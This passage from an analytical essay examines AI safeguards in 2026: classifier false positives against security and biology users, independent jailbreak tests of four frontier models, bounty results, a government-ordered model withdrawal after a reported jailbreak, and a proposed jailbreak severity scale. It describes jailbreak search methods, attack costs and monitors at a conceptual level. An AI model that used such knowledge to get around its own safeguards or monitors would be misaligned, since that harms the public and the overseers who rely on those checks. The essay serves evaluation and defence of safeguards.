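Widening the margin stops four more malicious requests and blocks almost 40,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each malicious request stopped. That could be worthwhile if one of the four would have led to an attack on a power grid, but not if a search engine could have answered all four. A fallback makes the tradeoff more acceptable, since most people blocked by mistake still get an answer from a capable model. Training a better classifier avoids the tradeoff but takes time.

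A filter that catches 95% of malicious requests may give more protection than that figure suggests when an attack needs several forbidden answers. If an attack needs ten, and each has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that all ten do is about one in ten trillion. The real chance is higher because a jailbreak that works on one request often works on the next. The filter's resistance to reusable jailbreaks therefore matters more than its average catch rate.

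### The cost to legitimate users

Anthropic says less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions have a fallback, but that is an average over all users, most of whom rarely ask about security or biology. If 4% of sessions involved security work and four-fifths of those triggered a fallback, they would account for only 3.2% of all sessions. Specialists could therefore be unable to use the model for most of their work while the overall rate stayed below 5%.

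According to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French article from June, security researchers soon complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, which they believed reacted to keywords. Some critics considered this sufficient reason to reject the model. Anthropic's classifiers are not keyword lists, but a classifier trained on examples of attacks may well react to the vocabulary that defenders and attackers share.

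*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 in June because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench test, the fallback rate was 100%, so the result would have measured Opus 4.8, the weaker model.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, a technique that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic said the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. These false positives affected ordinary programmers as well as security specialists, even though the filters are supposed to allow benign work such as debugging.

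Biologists could use the model even less at first, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about health, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged in August. By then the company had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now usually get Fable 5 itself to explain a laboratory result or a symptom.

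Professional research is harder to separate from misuse. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone looking for a poison might ask many of the same questions. Fable 5 therefore still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

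With Fable 5.1 in September, some cybersecurity users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). ITPro described this as 60% fewer false positives, but not every intervention is a false positive. Anthropic had also started to allow searches for flaws in source code, so part of the reduction probably came from permitting work that the old filter had blocked on purpose. Users benefit either way, but the classifier itself improved only if it made fewer errors.

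Separate evidence suggests that it did improve. Anthropic took a sample of security-related sessions from older Claude models, had an AI system pick out the purely defensive ones, and ran each model's filters on them. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. The result depends on Anthropic's own definition of defensive work. Sonnet 5's filters blocked few of these sessions, but in another test they missed some attempts to find flaws in compiled programs that they should have blocked.

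Even with 60% fewer false positives, the filter in the first row of the illustrative table would block about 4,000 harmless requests for every 95 malicious ones. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

Specialists still face these blocks with Fable 5.2. Anthropic's help page, which covers all three Fable models, says they can assist with routine cybersecurity but tells users to expect "high fallback rates", and it still advises against using them for professional biology. If a classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, the customer pays for the request and the unfinished text, and then for the replacement answer from Opus. Specialists who need fewer blocks still have to go through the gatekeeping that a public release was supposed to let them avoid.

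### How OpenAI handles the same problem

OpenAI used fallbacks before Anthropic released Fable 5. When it introduced GPT-5.3-Codex in February, its classifiers sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, as OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains. These checks applied to whole accounts, so a developer whose work looked suspicious could lose access to the stronger model until they verified their identity. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so a mistake would affect only one request.

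For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines refusal training, classifiers and later monitoring, much as Anthropic does. It has put particular effort into refusal training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusal training can reduce the need for a wide margin in the filters, because the classifiers have fewer dangerous requests to stop.

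OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This can make a filter much more precise. Suppose that, in the earlier example, OpenAI could identify 10,000 of the million requests as coming from suspicious accounts, and that these included half of the malicious ones. One in 200 requests in that group would be malicious, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so stricter rules there would inconvenience far fewer honest users for each attack they stopped. The drawback is that an honest user whose account looks suspicious has more requests refused, while a criminal using a stolen account in good standing faces only the ordinary rules. Anthropic has begun to consider account signals for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 to reduce false positives.

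OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But OpenAI tested the model without its external filters, so the result does not show how often customers get blocked. OpenAI expected the complete system to cause more friction at launch than the company ultimately wanted.

Some of that friction comes from a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for steps that nobody authorised, in case the model causes harm without any malicious user. OpenAI said the monitor could interrupt long-running tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, users may be able to review the action and let the task continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

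## How hard are the safeguards to jailbreak?

These blocks and interruptions are worth the trouble only if the safeguards stop people who are determined to get past them. Developers don't promise that they always will. In June Anthropic called it "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* went further and said that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Since people can nearly always jailbreak a model, it is more useful to ask how much time, skill and money they need to find a universal jailbreak.

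Jailbreaking frontier models now takes much more effort. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about leading a British government team that tests safeguards, Davies reported that the team had broken every frontier model it tried. But Computer Weekly reports that the time testers at the AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference for some kinds of harmful request.

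Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That much effort would not deter a criminal group that hopes to steal millions, so it matters a lot how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $20,000 to find. The attacker pays $10,000 per day of use if the developer notices and blocks it after two days, but only $200 per day if nobody notices for 100 days.

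### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The best comparison between companies comes from FAR.AI, a research non-profit. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues attacked the leading models of four developers with the same set of jailbreaks. They started from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 variants, and one experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. FAR.AI paid for the queries itself. A year earlier, it had found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 and helped both companies fix them, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

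The requests covered five areas of harm: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each variant on eight requests per area and dropped it if it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests, applied the same cutoff, and ran those that passed on all 72 requests for the area. They called a variant universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

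| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every area |
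| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every area |

The two cost columns measure different things. The average of $58 for Grok 4.5, the model from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, is what FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 were very similar. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker with their tools would spend to find a first jailbreak in a given area, counting near-duplicates as less than a full discovery. This estimate assumes the attacker tries each variant on a few requests before testing it thoroughly. An attacker who skipped that step would still pay only $719 to $954 for Grok 4.5.

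FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area, but the technical report reports no universal jailbreak for that model in biology from either search. This was an improvement on Grok 4.3, for which the expert had found ten. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

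On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Both searches were most successful in the same areas, so the expert mainly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already found.

FAR.AI published a minimal standard for safeguards along with the results. A model meets it if nobody can get reliable help with the five kinds of harm by using the common jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection or easily discovered combinations of them. The standard requires only defences that other developers already use and have described publicly, so a company that fails it has left out protection it could have had. Passing shows much less, because a model that resists all the common jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to an uncommon one.

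### What zero successes shows

A jailbreak may exist even if a search finds none. If about 0.3% of all variants worked, 1,000 random tries would still have a 5% chance of missing every one of them (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). FAR.AI's result is therefore compatible with up to 0.3% of the variants working against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The building blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be some 300,000 working jailbreaks, though many would be nearly identical.

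FAR.AI divided its sample about equally among 23 basic approaches and chose the remaining parts of each variant at random, rather than drawing evenly from all 100 million variants. The 0.3% is therefore a limit on the average across approaches. Each approach got only about 43 random tries. If a model were vulnerable to just one approach, nearly 7% of the variants using it could work and the search would still have a 5% chance of finding none.

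The 500 expert variants make such a high rate less likely. They are not a random sample, but 500 failures in a row would be surprising if a similar expert's variants worked more than 0.6% of the time. The expert's variants succeeded 12 times as often as random ones on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If expertise helps at least 12-fold against the stronger models too, no more than about 0.05% of random variants work on them, which would still be up to 50,000 out of 100 million. But expertise may help less against well-defended models, because they could have different weak points from the ones this expert had learned to look for.

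The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning. It is the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at the highest success rate that the 1,000 failures allow, so the true average could be higher. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same figure in biology, where random search also found nothing. At a success rate of 0.3%, one attacker in ten would find a working variant within the first 35 tries, for about a tenth of the average cost.

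FAR.AI graded the answers automatically, and a comparison with human graders showed that its system missed 24% of successful jailbreaks. A variant that worked on 80% of the requests would score only about 62% and would not count as universal, so the true totals for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are probably higher. Missed jailbreaks are less of a concern for the strong models, because people also read 200 randomly chosen answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two companies, and found no successful jailbreaks after a second review.

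A bigger limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can work especially well against the best-defended models, where attacks that don't adjust stop making progress, but that they cost too much to run across so many requests. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that passed it. The test also used ordinary chat messages with at most a few scripted follow-ups, whereas a serious hacker would have the model work through a long task with tools.

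FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 around the end of June and found no universal jailbreak with either search. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts had already found one. It got prohibited help on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in long tasks with tools. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI's test. Even so, a few skilled people who can study a model and adjust their attacks may break safeguards that withstood 1,500 ready-made ones.

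### What the government testers found

AISI, which the British government funds, also tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the launch. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not get it to complete long attacks reliably, but they were still working on this when Anthropic published the results.

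Testers define "universal jailbreak" differently, so their claims are not always comparable. Anthropic said that nobody had found one, which is correct under its own definition of a jailbreak that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, including long ones. FAR.AI's definition requires success on only three-quarters of a set of chat requests. AISI's first jailbreak might have met that lower standard after a few hours, but AISI did not say how often it worked.

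AISI warned against using these interim results to rank Fable 5 against other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The results are still the best public evidence of what skilled attackers could do to Fable 5 at launch, since the testers did not work for Anthropic and could choose their own approach. The safeguards prevented reliable help with complete attacks for a few days but did not prevent answers to single questions, which was fairly close to Anthropic's aim.

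Less evidence is available from the American side. Anthropic reported that researchers at CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and the new classifier it trained in June, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of the government's view, and it is hard to know how much weight to give it without details of the hours spent testing, the methods used and any failures.

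### Bounties and hired testers

Much of the remaining evidence comes from people the developers pay. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan ran a bounty programme that rewarded people for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic also hired specialist firms and, according to the Fable 5.1 system card, did so again for that model in September.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
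|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | At least ten days | One working exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
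| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacks on 24 coding tasks and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful information on two questions |

Anthropic's figure of about 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak comes from the public bounty. Anthropic estimated the hours, and almost none of them were spent attacking Fable 5 itself. They average 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts, so many people probably tried something quickly and moved on. Unlike real attackers, participants also could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic acknowledges these limits.

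Anthropic's own automated attacker could make up to 400 requests per task and return to an earlier point whenever the safeguards stopped it. It completed 57% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. According to SC Media, Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. Anthropic repeated the test on Fable 5.1 with some new tasks and found it about as robust as Fable 5.

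When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench without trying to evade the filters, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to build an exploit. But the flag came after 27 steps on average, so the model had often worked on the problem for a while before it was blocked.

Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 show how hard it can be to decide what counts as a jailbreak. In four sessions, testers produced a working exploit, but only by combining Fable 5.1's answers with the work of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic did not count these as failures of the safeguards because Fable 5.1 had given only answers that its policy allows. It expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1. This would be easy to check by giving the weaker model the same tasks alone, and until someone does, the four exploits are a reason for some doubt.

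Such results still have some value even when the developer pays for them. A bounty gives testers the right incentive because they earn more if they break the model. Hourly pay gives them less reason to push hard, and a firm that wants the next contract may prefer not to embarrass its client. The private bounty was so difficult that Anthropic worried about losing participants and switched to hourly pay, which kept people working but removed the reward for success.

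A count from 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme, suggests a similar trend with less involvement from Anthropic. 0DIN tried the jailbreaks in its catalogue on three successive models, and 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It expected the last number to rise, because the June suspension cut the test short. The count also gives trivial and serious jailbreaks equal weight. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, reports a much larger automated test, which used 7,826 harmful requests and included Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed, and all three Claude models tested resisted most attacks.

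In April, OpenAI also offered a $25,000 bounty for the first prompt that could get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of the company's questions about dangerous biology, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The size of a prize is weak evidence of how hard a model is to break. An unclaimed prize would be good evidence of strong safeguards only if many capable people had tried to win it.

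OpenAI reports that internal and external testing found GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer tasks. It also checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model refused far fewer jailbreak attempts than Astra in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's classifiers may have stopped much of what GPT-5.6 Sol itself would have answered, which would explain both results. The results also suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on those classifiers, and that if an attacker got past Astra's classifiers, the model itself would refuse more often.

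Public evidence is scarcest for the newest models. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published comparable results from outside testers for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies may well have kept or improved their safeguards, but results for earlier models don't necessarily apply to new ones, because a new model can respond differently to an old jailbreak and each release may come with retrained classifiers.

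### Does a strong barrier help if another model is easy to break?

FAR.AI subtitled its launch post "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker whom Fable 5 turns away can try Grok 4.5 instead. If both could give the same help, the attacker would pay the lower jailbreaking cost, which for chemical weapons was about $102. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 would make no difference to that attacker. If SpaceXAI raised its safeguards to the level of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lowest cost among the four models would triple to $307. If SpaceXAI and Google both matched Anthropic and OpenAI, it would rise to more than $14,200.

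This is a strong argument for a common minimum, but a much weaker one for calling Anthropic's barrier useless, because the four models may not give the same help. FAR.AI checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or how much they would add to what an attacker could already do. F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, found that the latest flagship models had become similar in average performance, while their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. But models with similar average performance can differ greatly in a dangerous skill.

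Safeguards on the best model matter most when weaker models can't give an attacker the same help. In Anthropic's test on Firefox flaws, Mythos 5 built a working exploit in 88% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so in June an attacker who could jailbreak only Opus 4.8 got far less help with exploits than one who could jailbreak Fable 5. For a well-known chemical weapon, a weaker model may already provide all the information an attacker lacks, in which case strong safeguards on the best model protect very little.

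FAR.AI's results for biology, where Amodei fears that defences would take years, are better than the weakest-link argument might suggest. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models. Adaptive attacks might have found one, but unlike in chemistry, an attacker could not simply switch from Fable 5 to a model that was obviously easy to jailbreak.

Strong safeguards can also slow attackers down. As FAR.AI points out, someone who has to try several models may give up or attract attention before finding one that works. This depends on each company watching for failed attempts. It would work better if companies warned one another about suspicious customers, since an attacker banned by Anthropic can otherwise open an account with a competitor the same day.

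Honest users, such as security researchers whose work Fable 5 blocks, may also switch to models with weaker safeguards. A strict developer can therefore lose customers to a careless one without making anyone safer. A minimum standard for all developers would reduce this problem. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, which would give companies such as SpaceXAI and Google a commercial reason to catch up. Google has released Gemini 4 Argon since July, so its position may have changed.

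No such standard would stop people from using open-weight models without safeguards. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in November, an attacker who wants hacking skills at the level of Mythos 5 has had little reason to spend $14,200 on jailbreaking Fable 5.

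## When is a jailbreak serious enough to withdraw a model?

In June 2026 no open-weight model could match Mythos 5, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 mattered more than it would now. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government responded to one reported jailbreak with an order that took the model off the market for almost three weeks. Dozens of security experts thought the finding was far too minor to justify the order. The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic has since proposed a scale.

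### The first disputed jailbreak

Soon after Fable 5 launched on 9 June, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past its safeguards.

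This is plausible because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so anyone testing Fable 5's limits will collect some answers that Opus 4.8 wrote. But only Anthropic has the logs that show which model wrote each answer. The two sides also seem to have meant different things by a jailbreak. Anthropic counts only methods that get past its core safeguards, including the separate classifiers, and give real help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Someone who counts every answer the model should have refused will report many more jailbreaks.

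### Amazon's report and the order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of Glasswing's launch partners. In launch week, its researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to provide information that the safeguards should have blocked, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

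There are conflicting accounts of the next day. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the source, the caller cited a "national security threat" but gave no further details. At least five other companies had called officials by then.

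The Commerce Department's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. Lawyers have questioned whether the law allows such an order.

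Officials feared that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Amazon's public statement said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

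The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. Nolan (2026) also mentioned reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

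These worries would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Glasswing partners had that model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new.

### What did the jailbreak unlock?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. She appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. Moussouris wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused at first, but the researchers then got results with requests that she considers ordinary defensive work, followed by several manual steps. She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse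 at repairing software.

Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the report, but she has said the company is not paying her, according to an account Willison quoted. Dozens of other experts signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the report, so their letter is weaker evidence about the finding itself. They also went too far in claiming that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The claim is defensible for finding vulnerabilities, but in Anthropic's Firefox test Mythos 5 built a working exploit about ten times as often as Opus 4.8.

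After the order, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. In one case Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same. One of them was Claude Haiku 4.5, described in the mtslive newsletter *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* as Anthropic's smallest and cheapest model. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

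This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the method could have unlocked, because tests on known and planted flaws cannot show whether it would have let Fable 5 find subtle flaws that other models miss. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in the report. A better test would use the method on difficult, unfamiliar code and compare Fable 5's results with a weaker model's.

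Amazon's finding looks less serious than AISI's finding, before the launch, that testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack. If Amazon's finding justified withdrawing the model, AISI's should have been enough to stop its release.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's collection of common jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that a universal jailbreak got it to help with cyberattacks. There is no sign that the government asked OpenAI to withdraw it. Anthropic said that the standard the government applied to Fable 5 would stop almost every new frontier release. It had a commercial interest in saying so, but these cases suggest it was largely right.

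### How Fable 5 came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended two days later without an agreement. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, they eventually settled for a single filter aimed at the one technique Amazon had reported. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls.

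A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker.

It is hard to see how this filter could justify both the order and the return. If the technique exposed a dangerous ability, someone could still find another route to it after the filter blocked this one. If the ability was harmless, the filter mainly made the model worse, because it also flagged more routine debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. She later complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders (Moussouris). The filter did show officials that Anthropic would act on a report,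 which may have mattered as much as what it blocked.

Withdrawing a model can also weaken security. Scientific American warned that sudden withdrawals could push defenders, especially outside the United States, towards weaker tools, Chinese systems or workarounds that are harder to monitor. Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla later fixed. An organisation in the middle of similar work would have abruptly lost access to the model.

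mtslive was more forgiving of the government, which had acted on urgent information from a company with reasons to favour Anthropic and had reversed itself in less than three weeks. This is a reasonable defence of the first day or two. It is a poor defence of the rest, because Anthropic told officials on that Friday that other models could do the same. They could probably have checked this within days by giving the same tasks to GPT-5.5.

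### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The dispute was partly about jailbreak severity, which the two sides had no agreed way to measure. While the models were still offline, Politico reported that a deal to restore them would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks, as Herrera and Nolan noted. Anthropic outlined a framework on 30 June and published a fuller draft by 3 July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

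The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CJS has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
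|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
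| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain is about skill at hacking, and ease of weaponisation is about skill at using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be hard to perform and still give a huge advantage to anyone who manages it. Poor answers reduce the capability gain. If only a few of the exploits a model writes work, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

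The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The grader may raise this level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; it cannot be fixed soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks. If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

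Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that let attackers run their own code on affected machines. It became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the rating severe. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the gain would be zero because every scanner already detects it, so the rating would be CJS-0.

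Anthropic gives its highest rating, CJS-4, to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack. A standard database attack copied from common tutorials gets the lowest rating, CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

### How would Amazon's finding score?

The ratings in this table are the author's own, based on the public facts.

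| Axis | Public facts | Author's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight tested reproduced the exploit demonstration | Zero |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, but the public accounts describe a narrow range of tasks | Low |
| Ease of weaponisation | Moussouris considered the bypass easy, according to Kahn (2026), but it took several manual steps | Medium |
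| Discoverability | The report was confidential at first, but the press had published the key detail by 15 June | Low at first, then high |

The finding scores zero for capability gain, so it is rated CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. This rating depends on Anthropic's tests of the weaker models, although the open letter also said that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Pliny's answers about hacking would get the same rating if Anthropic described them correctly. The answers about chemistry and explosives fall outside the scale, which covers only cybersecurity.

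A small disagreement about capability gain could change the rating a lot. If a grader gave Amazon's finding even the lowest score above zero, the other three axes would count too. Because the technique was easy to find by 15 June, the rating might then jump by more than one level. Officials who believed the jailbreak had unlocked dangerous abilities disagreed with Anthropic about capability gain. With an agreed scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run first.

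### Who should do the grading?

Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale and would use it to grade failures of its own safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have an incentive to understate how severe a jailbreak is, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Most developers also keep their grading rules secret, so one may give little attention to a finding that another would treat as an emergency. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

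Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome CJS as a start and want other developers to join in and extend it beyond cybersecurity. Outsiders can use the published rules to redo a rating, but only if they have the facts. Anthropic could still rate a finding at zero based on tests that nobody else can inspect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent expert to hear appeals. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. Later, a clearinghouse could grade reports for the whole industry and coordinate fixes, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

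People who find jailbreaks also have incentives to overstate their severity. A tester may earn more money or attention from a high rating, and a competitor may benefit from public alarm. An independent grader would protect developers from exaggerated claims. In June, officials would probably have given more weight to a CJS-0 rating from a body with no stake in Fable 5 than they gave to Anthropic's assurances.

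### What counts as an existing tool?

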